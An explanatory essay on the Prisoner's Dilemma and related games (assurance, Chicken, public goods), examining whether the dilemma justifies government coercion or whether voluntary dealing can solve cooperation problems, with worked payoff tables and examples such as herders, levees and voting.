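# The Prisoner's Dilemma as an argument for government coordination or market self-correction

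## What is the Prisoner's Dilemma?

The Prisoner's Dilemma is a game in which each player does better by acting against the others' interests, whatever the others do, but when they all do so, they all end up worse off than if they had all cooperated. It comes from game theory, the branch of mathematics that studies choices whose results depend on what other people choose. Economists, biologists and philosophers use it to model why people fail to cooperate when cooperation would benefit all of them.

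The dilemma also has a political use. *Physics Breakthrough Disproves Fundamental Assumptions of the Chicago School* (2023) quotes the law professor Picker's remark that people often see it as one of the main theoretical justifications for government intrusion into private decisions. Defenders of markets start from the same payoffs but reply that people who deal freely with one another find their own ways out.

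### The prisoners and their choices

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997, last revised October 2025) gives the story the game is named after. Police have arrested Tanya and Cinque for robbing a bank and are holding them in separate cells. Each cares much more about personal freedom than about the other's fate. A prosecutor offers both the same deal. If one confesses and the other stays silent, the first goes free and the second serves a long sentence. If both confess, the prosecutor convicts both but arranges early parole. If both stay silent, the prosecutor can get only token sentences for possessing firearms.

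Tanya is better off confessing whatever Cinque does. If Cinque stays silent, she goes free by confessing and gets a token sentence by staying silent. If Cinque confesses, she gets a long sentence either way, but confessing gets her early parole. Cinque reasons the same way, so both confess, and both serve more time than if both had stayed silent.

Game theorists say a player cooperates by making the move that serves the players jointly, and defects by making the move that serves that player at the other's expense. Here, cooperating means staying silent, because the term refers to cooperation with the other prisoner, not the prosecutor. Four letters stand for the payoffs: T (temptation) for defecting alone, R (reward) for mutual cooperation, P (punishment) for mutual defection, and S (sucker's payoff) for cooperating alone. Each cell below lists the first player's payoff first.

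| | Second player cooperates | Second player defects |
|---|---|---|
| **First player cooperates** | R, R | S, T |
| **First player defects** | T, S | P, P |

The game is a Prisoner's Dilemma when T > R > P > S. This definition depends only on the order of the payoffs, not on the size of the gaps between them. The players do not have to be selfish, because the payoffs rank outcomes by whatever each player wants. Two people raising money for rival charities could face the same dilemma as two bank robbers.

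### Why defection wins

The American political economist Elinor Ostrom, who won the 2009 Nobel prize in economics for work on shared natural resources, described a version of the game in which two herders share a meadow (*Reflections on the Commons*, 1990). The meadow can feed a limited number of animals well for a season. A herder cooperates by grazing half that number and defects by grazing as many as seem likely to sell at a profit. If both cooperate, each earns 10 units of profit. If both defect, each earns nothing. If only one defects, that herder earns 11 and the other loses 1.

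| | Second herder cooperates | Second herder defects |
|---|---|---|
| **First herder cooperates** | 10, 10 | -1, 11 |
| **First herder defects** | 11, -1 | 0, 0 |

If the second herder cooperates, the first earns 11 by defecting and 10 by cooperating. If the second herder defects, the first earns 0 by defecting and -1 by cooperating. Defecting is better by one unit in both cases, so it is a dominant strategy, meaning a choice that is best for a player whatever the others choose. The second herder faces the same payoffs and has the same dominant strategy.

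The argument requires only that each herder know their own payoffs. Neither has to guess what the other is thinking, trust the other to be rational, or know the other's profits.

Mutual defection is also the game's only Nash equilibrium, named after the mathematician John Nash, which is an outcome from which no player gains by changing only their own choice. If both herders cooperate, either can raise their payoff from 10 to 11 by defecting. If only one defects, the other can go from -1 to 0 by defecting too. If both defect, a herder who switches to cooperating drops from 0 to -1, so neither will switch alone. Yet both would prefer the 10 they get from mutual cooperation, and mutual defection is only the third best of the four outcomes for each of them.

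A herder who defects gains 1 and costs the other 11, whichever move the other makes. The pair's combined profit falls from 20 to 10 with one defection and to 0 with two. Each herder counts the gain of 1 and ignores the loss of 11 because the other herder bears it. Economists call this an externality, a cost or benefit that falls on people outside the transaction that causes it.

The result depends on Ostrom's conditions. The herders choose independently, play only once, and cannot make a binding agreement, meaning a promise that someone will reliably enforce. The result also depends on the order of the payoffs. If a herder earned more from restraint than from overgrazing when the other showed restraint, defection would no longer dominate. The game would then be an assurance game, in which each player wants to cooperate if the others will.

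### The origin of the game and its name

Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised the game in early 1950 at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute that had recruited mathematicians after the Second World War to study military strategy. They persuaded two colleagues to play it a hundred times in a row, and John Nash sent them a comment on the results that anticipated much of the later theory of repeated games. Flood (1958) published the work in a journal article, *Some Experimental Games*, as part of a set of six experiments and analyses on how people actually play and bargain. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Flood and Dresher seem to have been interested in the game because they thought it was a counterexample to the idea that Nash equilibria are the natural solutions of games. Nash's own 1950 doctoral dissertation includes a game with the same structure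 as the second of six examples, but he gives it no special attention.

Albert Tucker, a Princeton mathematician, came up with the prisoner story in May 1950 to explain the game to an audience of psychologists at Stanford. His one-page handout, "A Two-Person Dilemma", remained unpublished for decades. Rasmusen (2005) recalls finding conflicting citations for the game in the 1980s and learning of the handout in a letter from Tucker. In Tucker's version, a prisoner who confesses alone receives a reward of one unit while the other pays a fine of two. If both confess, each pays a fine of one, and if neither does, both go free. The payoffs are therefore T = 1, R = 0, P = -1 and S = -2, which satisfy the required order T > R > P > S.

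Many writers also credit Tucker with the name, but the handout does not contain it. *Does the Prisoner's Dilemma Refute the Coase Theorem?* (Guerra-Pujol and Martínez-García, 2014) traces the first published account to *Games and Decisions*, a 1957 textbook by Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa, where "the prisoner's dilemma" already appears as the name of a popular story. The mistaken credit may come from a 1983 reprint of the handout that added the name to its title.

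### From two players to many

Political arguments usually involve many parties, such as fishing fleets, taxpayers or whole countries, so economists use a many-player relative of the dilemma called the public goods game. A public good, such as national defence or clean air, is one that people can enjoy without paying for it or using it up. Someone who benefits from others' contributions without contributing is free riding.

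Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Variance, norms and cooperative behavior in public goods games*, used a typical public goods game in the laboratory. Four players each receive 20 units of money and decide how much to keep and how much to put into a common pot. The experimenters double the pot and share it equally among the four, whatever each has put in. Each player therefore ends up with 20 units, minus their own contribution, plus half of the total contributions. A unit put into the pot returns 2 units to the group but only 0.5 to the person who gave it, who could have kept the whole unit.

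Suppose for simplicity that each player gives everything or nothing. One player's payoffs are then these:

| Number of the other three who give everything | Payoff from giving 20 | Payoff from giving 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 20 |
| 1 | 20 | 30 |
| 2 | 30 | 40 |
| 3 | 40 | 50 |

Giving nothing is 10 units better in every row, so it is the dominant strategy. But if all four people follow it, they finish with 20 each, when they could have had 40. The corner figures rank the same way as in the original dilemma, with T = 50, R = 40, P = 20 and S = 10. In general, the dilemma exists when the pot is multiplied by a number greater than 1 but less than the number of players, according to the textbook chapter *Some Classic Simultaneous-Move Games*. A multiplier above 1 means the group gains from each contribution, while one below the number of players means the contributor gets back less than they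 gave. Wang, Hilbe and Zhang (2026) point out in *The dynamics of cooperation in asymmetric public goods games* that, unlike in the original dilemma, players can choose how much to cooperate. In a single round, the only equilibrium is still that no one contributes.

Real players do not all behave this way. In the 2024 experiment, 120 people each stated what they would give if the other three gave 10 units on average. They decided once for each of three ways the others' gifts could produce that average, with no later rounds in which generosity might earn them more. In all three cases, 42.5 per cent gave nothing, which is the free riding that the theory predicts. The rest gave something in at least one case, so most of the participants cannot have been considering money alone. The average gift was only about 5 units out of 20 when each of the other three gave 10, and it fell to about 3 when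 the others' gifts were very unequal.

Each unit put in the pot produces 2 units, of which 1.5 go to the other three players. This benefit to others is an externality, and a self-interested contributor ignores it. *Decisions of Public Goods Game Through the lens of Game Theory* (2025) derives the general result for people who can give any amount. Each person stops giving once the private benefit of another unit no longer exceeds its private cost. Because everyone ignores the benefits to others, the group ends up with too little of the good. The paper adds that the problem worsens as the group grows. If the pot still doubles but 40 people share it, a contributor gets back 0.05 of each unit instead of 0.5.

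That last step holds for a pot of money that people divide, but less clearly for a true public good, which they don't divide. A street lamp lights my way home equally well whether the street has four residents or forty. If the lamp is worth less to me than it would cost me, I have the same reason to free ride on either street, though the benefit to others that I ignore is at least ten times as large on the street with forty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a similar objection from Brennan and Brooks, that in realistic cases the incentive to defect does not depend on the number of players. It rises with the number who already cooperate, because each further contribution adds less.

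The herders' meadow is not strictly a public good either, since grass that one cow eats is gone for the next. But in both cases it is difficult to exclude people. A herder who shows restraint leaves more grass for everybody, including a neighbour who shows none. Ostrom considers this free-rider problem central to the Prisoner's Dilemma and the related models of collective action. The group may end up with no collective benefit or, when only some people contribute, with less than it would want.

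### Buying and selling as a dilemma

The Prisoner's Dilemma arises in defence and clean air, the standard cases in which economists expect markets to struggle, but also, more surprisingly, in ordinary trade. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Bill owns a blue cap and Rose owns a red one, but each likes the other's colour better. For either of them, having two caps would be better still, and having none would be worst. Each chooses whether to keep their own cap or give it to the other.

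Suppose Bill and Rose each value the cap they hold at $10 and the other's cap at $15. If they swap, each has a cap worth $15. If both keep what they have, each has $10. If Bill keeps his cap and Rose hands hers over, Bill has two caps worth $25 together and Rose has nothing. So T = 25, R = 15, P = 10 and S = 0. Whatever Rose does, Bill is $10 better off keeping his cap, and the same holds for Rose. On this reasoning, both will keep their own caps even though both want to trade.

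The dilemma does not depend on the particular prices. Let V be the value each person places on their own cap and kV the value each places on the other's, where k must be greater than 1 for both to gain from a swap. Then T = V + kV, R = kV, P = V and S = 0, which are always in the order of a Prisoner's Dilemma. Any trade in which either side could keep its own goods and take the other's has this form. Two people swapping caps by hand may hardly notice the dilemma, since each can hold on until the other lets go, but a customer who pays in advance for goods sent by post is much more exposed to being cheated.

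The entry concludes that any market for mutually beneficial exchange must overcome the dilemma or avoid it. This makes it hard to treat the dilemma as a rare breakdown in an otherwise smooth system of trade. But people complete trades of this kind all day long, so it is just as hard to argue that the dilemma usually prevents cooperation. Something about the circumstances of an ordinary sale changes the payoffs or the players' choices, and the argument over government is largely about what that is and who has to supply it.

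### The two remedies

"Government coordination" here means that an external authority, usually a government, acts to bring about cooperation that the players would not reach alone. It may limit grazing and fine those who exceed the limits, or tax everyone and buy the public good itself. "Market self-correction" is the claim that voluntary dealing, reputation, property and contract will remove the bad outcome without new government action. Some remedies fit neither description well. Herders who write and enforce their own grazing rules are practising self-governance, which requires no official in charge of the meadow and need not involve trade.

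The second definition includes the word "new" because few defenders of markets have in mind a world with no government. Ostrom observes that those who want the state to run a shared resource, such as a meadow, and those who want to divide it into private property both rely on the state to change the rules. The first group wants the state to manage the resource indefinitely, while the second wants it to assign ownership and then leave management to the owners. She also describes a competitive market as a public good, since people can trade in it whether or not they have helped pay for its upkeep, and she doubts that any market lasts long without public institutions supporting it.

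Many people on both sides therefore accept a minimal state that protects property and enforces contracts. It stops Bill from taking Rose's cap and gives the customer who paid in advance somewhere to complain. The two sides disagree about the cases that remain. They dispute whether herders with access to courts and title deeds will still ruin the meadow, and whether officials with the power to stop them would do any better.

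## How does the argument from the dilemma to government run?

People who use the dilemma to defend government action often go straight from the payoffs to a law. The full argument has several steps in between:

1. In some important situation, people face a Prisoner's Dilemma.
2. People who face a Prisoner's Dilemma will defect.
3. Only coercion can get them to cooperate.
4. Only a state can supply that coercion.
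5. If the state steps in, it will in fact leave people better off.
6. A state is justified in coercing people when this makes them better off and nothing else would.

It follows that the state is justified in acting in that situation.

The claim that people will defect is the part of the argument closest to pure logic. The political theorist Michael Taylor (1987), in *Introduction to ‘The Possibility of Cooperation’*, sets out to criticise the argument but accepts this part. If the game is a one-off Prisoner's Dilemma and each player wants only to maximise their own payoff, defection follows, whatever the payoffs stand for. When real people cooperate, one explanation is that the payoff table left out something they care about, such as guilt or other people's welfare. In that case they were never in a Prisoner's Dilemma, and the mistake is in the factual claim that they were.

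Logic also shows that a one-off game has to change in some way before its players will cooperate. But whether the change must involve coercion, whether the coercion must come from a state, and whether a state will use it well are also questions of fact, and the answers could differ from one fishery to another. The rule about when a state may coerce people is a value judgement. It is easy to leave out, but without it the other premises only describe what a state could achieve.

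### Hobbes and Hume

Taylor finds the first full statement of the argument in *Leviathan* (1651), by the English philosopher Thomas Hobbes. Hobbes was mainly concerned with two public goods, peace at home and defence against foreign attack. Everyone would prefer a peace in which all show restraint to a "war of all against all", but without a state nobody has a reason to show restraint. The insecurity also keeps people from investing in anything with a later return, because someone else may take it first.

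Taylor reduces Hobbes's theory to two claims in game terms. First, without coercion, defecting is in each person's interest, although everyone prefers mutual cooperation. Second, the only way to get mutual cooperation is to set up a government strong enough to make cooperating in each person's interest.

Taylor admits that this summary is rather crude, and scholars disagree about which game fits Hobbes's text. *Why Hobbes' State of Nature is Best Modeled by an Assurance Game* (2009) argues for an assurance game. It cites John Rawls, Brian Barry and David Gauthier as scholars who use a one-off Prisoner's Dilemma instead, and Gregory Kavka as one who uses a repeated version. In an assurance game, people keep the peace once they trust others to keep it, so the sovereign's threats are useful mainly because they create that trust. In a one-off Prisoner's Dilemma, even a person who trusts others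 does better by attacking, so the threatened punishment has to outweigh the gain.

The Scottish philosopher David Hume gave a version in 1739 that depends on the size of the group. The philosopher Jonathan Anomaly quotes the passage in *Public goods and government action* (2015). Hume argued that two neighbours can agree to drain a meadow they own in common, because each can see that the project will fail if he does not do his part. A thousand people cannot, because the plan is too complicated to agree on and each looks for an excuse to leave the work and expense to the rest. Hume thought government could solve both problems, because magistrates can form a plan without consulting anyone else and have an interest of their own in serving any large part of their subjects. This is an early attempt to explain why a government would improve matters, and not just why it could.

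### Large groups and open pastures

In *The Logic of Collective Action*, the American economist Mancur Olson (1965) argued that rational, self-interested people will not act to achieve their common interests unless their group is quite small or there is "coercion or some other special device" to make them. According to Ostrom, this soon became known as the "zero contribution thesis". The label overstates Olson's certainty. Ostrom (1990), in *Governing the Commons*, points out that he left open whether groups of intermediate size would provide for themselves, and that he defined "intermediate" by how noticeable each person's actions are, not by the number of people.

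Taylor finds three reasons in Olson's book for expecting large groups to do worse. First, each member gets a smaller net benefit from the good. Second, one member is less likely to gain enough to pay for some of the good alone, and a few members are less likely to influence one another's choices. Third, organising everybody costs more. Taylor thinks organising costs do rise with group size in very many cases. But each member's benefit does not shrink for a good like the street lamp, because extra people neither crowd it nor make it more expensive.

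Olson's "special device" also allows remedies other than government. He meant a selective incentive, a private benefit that only contributors receive or a penalty that only non-contributors bear. Trade unions win higher wages for both members and non-members, so they have also offered their members sickness pay and support during disputes, and have run closed shops that bar non-members from the job. A union can provide these incentives itself, so Olson's reasoning gives little support to the claim that only a state can get a large group to cooperate.

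The ecologist Garrett Hardin insisted more strongly on coercion. His 1968 article on the "tragedy of the commons" describes a pasture open to all and is the source of Ostrom's herder game. Each herder keeps the whole gain from an extra animal but bears only a share of the damage from overgrazing. Suppose ten herders use a pasture that is already full. An extra animal gives its owner 1 unit but does 2 units of damage, which the ten herders share equally at 0.2 each. The owner is 0.8 better off and so has a reason to add the animal. But if all ten do the same, each gains 1 unit and bears 2 units of damage, for a net loss of 1.

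Hardin wrote in 1978 that to avoid ruin, people need "a coercive force outside their individual psyches", which he called a Leviathan after Hobbes. He thought the only alternatives to the commons were private enterprise and socialism. The political scientist William Ophuls, whom Ostrom also quotes, considered the case for a government with major coercive powers "overwhelming".

Whaling provides some of the better evidence for this view. Taylor describes how whalers in the 1950s and 1960s brought the blue and fin-back whales close to extinction, although they knew they were killing far more than the populations could replace. Seventeen countries had set up the International Whaling Commission to regulate the catch, but it could not enforce its decisions. Its members often could not agree on the quotas that biologists recommended, and some countries broke the limits it did set. The voluntary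 agreement failed even though all the parties stood to gain from it. The case is weaker evidence that a state would have done better, since no state had authority over all the whaling countries.

### The textbook case for taxation

The economist Dwight Lee sets out the standard public goods argument in *The Cure Can Be Worse than the Disease* (2002), a column for the Foundation for Economic Education, an American free-market organisation. In his example, a hundred people live on a flood plain, and a levee would be worth $500 to each of them and cost $250 per person. Lee says each resident is better off not paying, whatever the others do, so nobody pays and the levee never gets built. If the government makes everyone choose between a $250 tax and jail, and spends the money on the levee, each resident gains $250.

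Suppose every $250 buys a hundredth of the flood protection. A resident who pays $250 gets $5 of the benefit, and the other 99 get $495 combined. Whatever the neighbours do, paying leaves the resident $245 worse off than not paying.

Lee applies the same reasoning to theft and fraud. When everyone else is honest, a person can do better by stealing than by working. As some people start to steal, honest work pays less, so more people join them. Severe enough penalties stop this, and most people think only government can impose them. The argument for courts and police therefore has the same form as the argument for levees. Defenders of markets who want the state to enforce contracts have already accepted this form of argument, so they have to object to its premises in particular cases. A few writers deny that even contract law needs a state, and Lee cites Bruce Benson and David Friedman as having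 made strong arguments that private arrangements could enforce it.

Lee's own objections are mostly to the claims of fact. He complains that almost every organised interest group in America has called its activities vital to national defence. His examples include wool subsidies, defended on the grounds that soldiers need clothes, and a programme for storing feathers in case the army needed down jackets for an arctic war. He also thinks government action is poorly informed and almost always makes the problem worse. That last claim is very strong, and the column supports it only with examples of bad subsidies, without counting successes and failures.

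### How a fine changes the game

Ostrom models the case for central control by adding a government agency to the herder game. The agency knows how many animals the meadow can feed, catches every herder who grazes too many, and fines each offender 2 units of profit. A herder who defects alone now earns 9 instead of 11. If both defect, each loses 2 instead of breaking even.

| | Second herder cooperates | Second herder defects |
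|---|---|---|
| **First herder cooperates** | 10, 10 | -1, 9 |
| **First herder defects** | 9, -1 | -2, -2 |

If the second herder cooperates, the first earns 10 by cooperating and 9 by defecting. If the second herder defects, the first loses 1 by cooperating and 2 by defecting. Cooperation is now the dominant strategy, so both herders cooperate and earn 10 each. Neither pays the fine, because the threat of it is enough to deter them from defecting.

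More generally, a fine of F reduces the payoff from defecting to T − F when the other player cooperates and P − F when the other player defects. The payoffs from cooperating remain R and S. Cooperation is therefore dominant when R > T − F and S > P − F, which means that the fine must exceed both T − R and P − S. In the herder game both differences are 1, so any fine above 1 is enough, even if it is less than the 11 units of harm that a defector causes the other herder.

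A fine that exceeds only one of the gaps produces a different game. Suppose a herder who held back while the other overgrazed lost 5 units instead of 1. With a fine of 2, each herder would do better to cooperate if the other cooperated (10 against 9), but to defect if the other defected (-2 against -5). The fine would have turned the dilemma into an assurance game, and two herders who each expected the other to defect would go on overgrazing and pay the fine. Only a fine above 5 would make cooperation dominant. If instead a lone cooperator still lost 1 but a lone defector earned 15, a fine of 2 would leave each herder better off overgrazing when the other held back and holding back when the other overgrazed.

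Ostrom stresses that this game assumes an agency that has accurate information, watches everyone, punishes reliably and costs nothing to run. Real agencies miss some offenders and punish some innocent people, which weakens the reason to cooperate. They also cost money to run. The fine raises the herders' combined profit from 0 to 20, so an agency that cost them more than 20 a season would leave them worse off than overgrazing the meadow.

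Governments can get the same result with other tools. A tax of 2 on a herder who exceeds the limit has the same effect as the fine. A subsidy of 2 for showing restraint raises the payoffs for cooperating to 12 and 1, against 11 and 0 for defecting, so it has to exceed the same two gaps. But when the subsidy works, the government has to pay it to both herders every season and may need a compulsory tax to raise the money. A legal duty to limit grazing works like a fine if there is a penalty for breaking it, but otherwise leaves these payoffs unchanged. Taylor similarly argues that when people follow a social norm only because others punish those who break it, the punishment is what solves the dilemma.

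A tax that pays for a public good makes contributing compulsory. In the four-player game with the doubled pot, a government that collected all 20 units from each player and put them in the pot would leave everyone with 40 instead of 20. The tax still needs a penalty for not paying. On the flood plain, a resident who refuses to pay saves $245 after allowing for the lost protection, so the penalty has to be worse than losing $245.

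### Why people might vote to be coerced

A herder who plans to overgraze can still want a law against overgrazing. Each herder does best, with a payoff of 11, when he grazes freely and the other holds back. A law that binds both herders rules this out, but each gets 10 under the law, compared with 0 without it.

Suppose the fine takes effect only if both herders vote for it. Neither can lose by voting yes, because that vote makes no difference if the other votes no, and raises their own profit from 0 to 10 if the other votes yes. A promise to show restraint would not work because, as Taylor notes, people have no more reason to keep such an agreement than they had to restrain themselves before making it.

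So a person can consistently vote for a tax and still dodge it given the chance, because the vote helps decide what everyone does, while dodging changes only what one person does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* explains pollution laws this way. One person's restraint makes no noticeable difference to the air, so people who want cleaner air pass laws that force everybody to pollute less. Anomaly suggests that such a law can count as a kind of cooperation for mutual advantage if everyone whose liberty it limits sees it as the only feasible way to reach a goal that benefits them all.

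The herders' vote assumes there is a body that can collect the fine. Taylor objects that people would have to solve another collective action problem to create and maintain that body.

### From efficiency to legitimacy

Taylor thinks the argument is appealing partly because the state seems to do only what everybody wants. Redistributing income appeals less obviously to common interests. But the herders and the flood-plain residents agree easily because the examples give each of them the same gain, and few real policies benefit everyone equally. Anomaly mentions public parks, which bother people with pollen allergies, and the protection of African lions, which sometimes eat people who live near them.

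Suppose ten of the hundred residents live on a hill and would get nothing from the levee. The total benefit falls from $50,000 to $45,000, which is still more than the cost of $25,000. Under the Kaldor–Hicks principle, which many welfare economists use, the levee is worth building because the winners could compensate the losers and still come out ahead. They don't actually have to pay this compensation, so the ten could lose $250 each. The plan would then fail the Pareto principle, under which a change must make someone better off and nobody worse off. It would pass if the other ninety paid about $278 each and the ten paid nothing. But the government would then have to find out who gains nothing from the levee, and residents who do benefit would have a reason to claim they don't, to avoid the tax.

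Applied strictly, the Pareto principle would block almost every policy, since someone nearly always loses. Some economists therefore apply it to the rules for making policy. A person might lose from a particular levee but expect to gain from a constitution that, for example, taxes people as far as possible in proportion to the benefits they receive. This answer only works if people can reasonably expect the gains to even out, so it offers little to a minority that expects to lose every time.

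Anomaly argues that widespread demand for a public good is "at best, a necessary condition" for government action. The demand is hard to measure. Lee's example simply gives the $500 figure, but a real government has to find it, and surveys are unreliable. In one survey, some people offered more to preserve each of three wilderness areas than to preserve all three together. Demand may also rest on false beliefs. In the early 2000s many parents in Britain and America wanted looser vaccination rules because they wrongly believed that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine caused autism. Anomaly suggests asking what people would want if they had stable and reasonably well-informed preferences. He recognises the danger that officials could defend repressive laws by claiming that better-informed citizens would want them.

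Some philosophers object to the coercion itself. David Schmidtz calls compulsory contributions paternalistic, though benign, because they benefit people in a way those people cannot manage for themselves. Anomaly prefers Gerald Dworkin's definition, on which a law is paternalistic only if it overrides a person's judgement about conduct that affects nobody else. Under that definition, a levee tax on people who want the levee is not paternalistic. For a resident who does not want it, whether the tax is paternalistic matters less than whether the other residents are entitled to make that resident pay.

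Anomaly also defends the economists who developed the theory of public goods against the charge that they treated every market failure as a reason for government to step in. Arthur Pigou, after whom taxes on harmful activities are often named, warned in 1932 against comparing real markets with an ideal government, since real authorities suffer from ignorance, interest-group pressure and corruption. Paul Samuelson claimed that a market failure made only a "prima facie case" for looking into the matter. Anomaly treats cost–benefit tests similarly. Failing one is a strong reason against a policy, but passing one gives the state only a reason to act that other considerations can outweigh.

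Taylor raises a further problem, which would remain even if everyone gained from the policy. The argument treats people's preferences as fixed and compares how well they are satisfied with and without a state. But living under a state may change what people want, and even make them less willing to cooperate without one. If so, their preferences under the state cannot show that they needed it in the first place.

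## Are the situations it is applied to really Prisoner's Dilemmas?

The argument for government begins with the claim that people in some situation face a Prisoner's Dilemma, but writers often assume this without checking the payoffs. For *Beyond the Prisoner's Dilemma*, the law professor Richard McAdams (2008) searched a database of law journals and found 3,051 documents that mention the dilemma. Only 121 mention the assurance game and 101 mention the game of Chicken, although he thinks both are at least as common in life. He suspects the dilemma attracts lawyers because a penalty can make everyone in it better off, so the case for a law looks uncontroversial. In many other games, the players want different solutions, and a law that picks one favours some of them over others.

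Changing a single payoff can turn a Prisoner's Dilemma into a different game. McAdams found several legal writers and a federal appeals judge who tell the prisoners' story so that both suspects go free if neither talks, while one who confesses alone serves a year. A prisoner who trusts the other to stay silent would then stay silent too, so this is an assurance game. In Tucker's handout, two silent prisoners also go free, but a lone confessor gets a reward, which preserves the dilemma.

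### Confidence and giving way

The assurance game is also known as the stag hunt, after a passage in Rousseau. Two hunters can catch a stag only by working together, but either can catch a hare alone. McAdams and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy both use these payoffs:

| | Second hunter hunts stag | Second hunter hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| **First hunter hunts stag** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **First hunter hunts hare** | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

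Each hunter does best by matching the other's expected choice. If the other hunts stag, hunting stag earns 4 instead of 3, and if the other hunts hare, hunting hare earns 3 instead of 0. Both hunting stag and both hunting hare are therefore equilibria. Both hunters prefer the stag, but each needs confidence that the other will hunt it too. If p is the probability that the other hunts stag, hunting stag earns 4p on average and hunting hare earns 3, so stag is the better choice only when p is above three-quarters. Two hunters who each thought the chances were even would both hunt hare. Talk helps more here than in a Prisoner's Dilemma because neither hunter gains by cheating a partner who cooperates.

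Bank runs do not seem to be Prisoner's Dilemmas, although McAdams cites several articles that call them a classic example. A depositor who expects everyone else to leave their money in the bank has no reason to withdraw, and most banks are stable most of the time. The label matters because, if a run is a failure of confidence, a believable guarantee of deposits could prevent it without penalising anyone who withdraws.

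Chicken takes its name from two drivers who speed towards each other. Each wants the other to swerve, but would rather swerve than crash. The order of the payoffs is T > R > S > P, so the worst outcome is mutual defection. Suppose two neighbours would each gain 5 units from a pump that drains their land. The pump costs 4 units, which they split if both are willing to pay.

| | Second neighbour pays | Second neighbour refuses |
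|---|---|---|
| **First neighbour pays** | 3, 3 | 1, 5 |
| **First neighbour refuses** | 5, 1 | 0, 0 |

Each neighbour would rather the other paid, but would buy the pump alone if the other refused. There are two equilibria in which one neighbour pays and the other doesn't, so they need some way to decide who pays. Without one, they might leave it to chance. If each pays with probability one-third, neither can do better by changing strategy alone, and there is a four in nine chance that nobody buys the pump.

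If the pump cost 6 units instead of 4, the payoffs would be T = 5, R = 2, P = 0 and S = -1, and the neighbours would be in a Prisoner's Dilemma. An observer who knew only that each neighbour hoped the other would pay could not tell which game they were playing.

### Three versions of the levee

The levee in Lee's column would be worth $500 to each of 100 residents and cost $250 per person. Lee argues that paying is pointless if few others pay and unnecessary if enough do. He overlooks the resident whose payment decides whether the levee is built. Whether such a resident can exist depends on how much protection different amounts of money would buy.

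If each payment adds a hundredth of the protection, no single payment is decisive, and the residents face the Prisoner's Dilemma described earlier, in which each resident who pays $250 gets $5 of benefit from it.

Now suppose the levee is useless unless all 100 pay, because any gap would let the water through, and nobody gets a refund if it fails. A resident who expects the other 99 to pay gains $250 by paying and nothing by refusing. A resident who expects even one refusal loses $250 by paying. This is an assurance game. Paying is worthwhile only if the chance that all 99 others pay is above one-half. If they decide independently, each of them has to be about 99.3 per cent likely to pay.

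Finally, suppose that 60 payments of $250 are enough, and that any extra money brings no further benefit.

| Number of other residents who pay | Gain from paying | Gain from refusing |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 59 | -$250 | $0 |
| Exactly 59 | $250 | $0 |
| 60 or more | $250 | $500 |

Nobody paying is an equilibrium, but so is exactly 60 people paying. None of the 60 would stop, because the levee would fail and leave them unprotected, and none of the other 40 would start, because they already have the protection for free. The dispute is over who pays, as in Chicken, and there are more than 10²⁸ ways to choose the 60.

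A tax of $150 on every resident would raise the same $15,000 and leave each of them $350 better off than with no levee. But compared with the equilibrium in which 60 people pay voluntarily, the payers would gain $100 each and the 40 free riders would lose $150 each. The tax's defenders can therefore no longer say that everyone would prefer it, though it may well be fairer.

### When nobody knows what the others will do

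The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy analyses voting as a game with the same structure. Suppose all 25 members of an electorate want a proposal to pass, and it needs 13 votes. Voting is a nuisance, but each of them would much rather put up with it than see the proposal fail. A supporter should vote if exactly 12 others do. Otherwise the extra vote makes no difference, because the proposal would fail even with it or pass without it. When everybody knows what the others will do, 13 people voting is an equilibrium.

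Without that knowledge, a supporter has to guess. If each of the other 24 has a 50 per cent chance of voting, the chance that exactly 12 do so is about 16 per cent. Voting is then worthwhile if winning is worth more than about six times the nuisance of voting. The encyclopedia's entry concludes that if supporters have almost no idea how many others will turn out, abstaining can become the better choice at every level of expected turnout, in which case the situation is a Prisoner's Dilemma again. According to the entry, only small, close-knit groups are likely to have enough information to avoid this.

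The problem grows quickly, as the levee that needs 60 payments shows. A payment there is most likely to be decisive if each of the other 99 residents independently has about a 60 per cent chance of paying. Even then, the chance that exactly 59 of them pay is only about 8 per cent, so a $250 payment buys about $41 of protection on average. If each has a 50 per cent chance of paying, the probability drops to 1.3 per cent. In a town of 10,000 that needs 6,000 payments, a payment has less than a 1 per cent chance of being decisive even under the most favourable assumption, and it buys about $4 of protection on average. No single estimate of how likely each of the others is to pay would make paying worthwhile in either place.

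These figures are based on the assumption that people decide separately, without knowing what the others choose. If the 100 residents decided one at a time in public, the first 40 could refuse to pay, because each of the last 60 would then know that the levee depended on them. The levee would be built, and who paid for it would depend on the order in which they decided.

### De Jasay's gamble

In *The Failure of Market Failure. Part II. The Public Goods Dilemma*, the economist Anthony de Jasay defends voluntary provision by arguing that economists have mistaken the public goods problem for a Prisoner's Dilemma. In his account, one person's payment can decide whether the good is provided. Someone who refuses to pay may therefore get a free ride, which is the best outcome, or cause the good to fail, which is the worst. Someone who pays gets the second-best outcome if everyone else pays and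 the third-best if some others don't. Neither choice is better in all cases, so people should choose as they would between two gambles, based on how likely others are to pay and how much they themselves want the good.

His ranking leaves out the resident who pays $250 towards a levee that then fails, and who is worse off than if he had paid nothing towards it. A refund would remove that loss, and the economist Robert Sugden builds one into his test of de Jasay's theory in *Suckers, Free Riders, and Public Goods* (1991). Sugden accepts that the theory works for two people, whose situation he recognises as Chicken, and then tests it on a larger group.

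In his example, a gallery needs 100 units to buy a painting, and 100 art lovers would value it equally. Each may pledge up to 2 units. If at least 50 people pledge, they split the cost equally; otherwise nobody pays. A pledge determines whether the gallery can buy the painting only when exactly 49 others have pledged. If more have, the pledger pays for a painting that the gallery would have bought anyway.

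Suppose each art lover is as likely to pledge as not. The chance that exactly 49 of the other 99 pledge is about 0.16 times the chance that more than 49 do. Sugden calculates that the painting must be worth about 13.5 units to each person for pledging to be worthwhile. That makes the total benefit 13.5 times the total cost, and even then the gallery has only a 54 per cent chance of getting the painting. If the benefit is five times the cost, the chance is below 3 per cent. If the benefit is twice the cost, as in Lee's original levee example, the chance is zero.

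So de Jasay is right that refusing to pay is not always a dominant strategy, but this does little to help large groups. For them to succeed in the way he describes, a narrow result has to be likely enough to justify paying, and a comfortable surplus has to be unlikely enough that people aren't tempted to free ride. This gets harder as the group grows, unless the good is worth many times what it costs.

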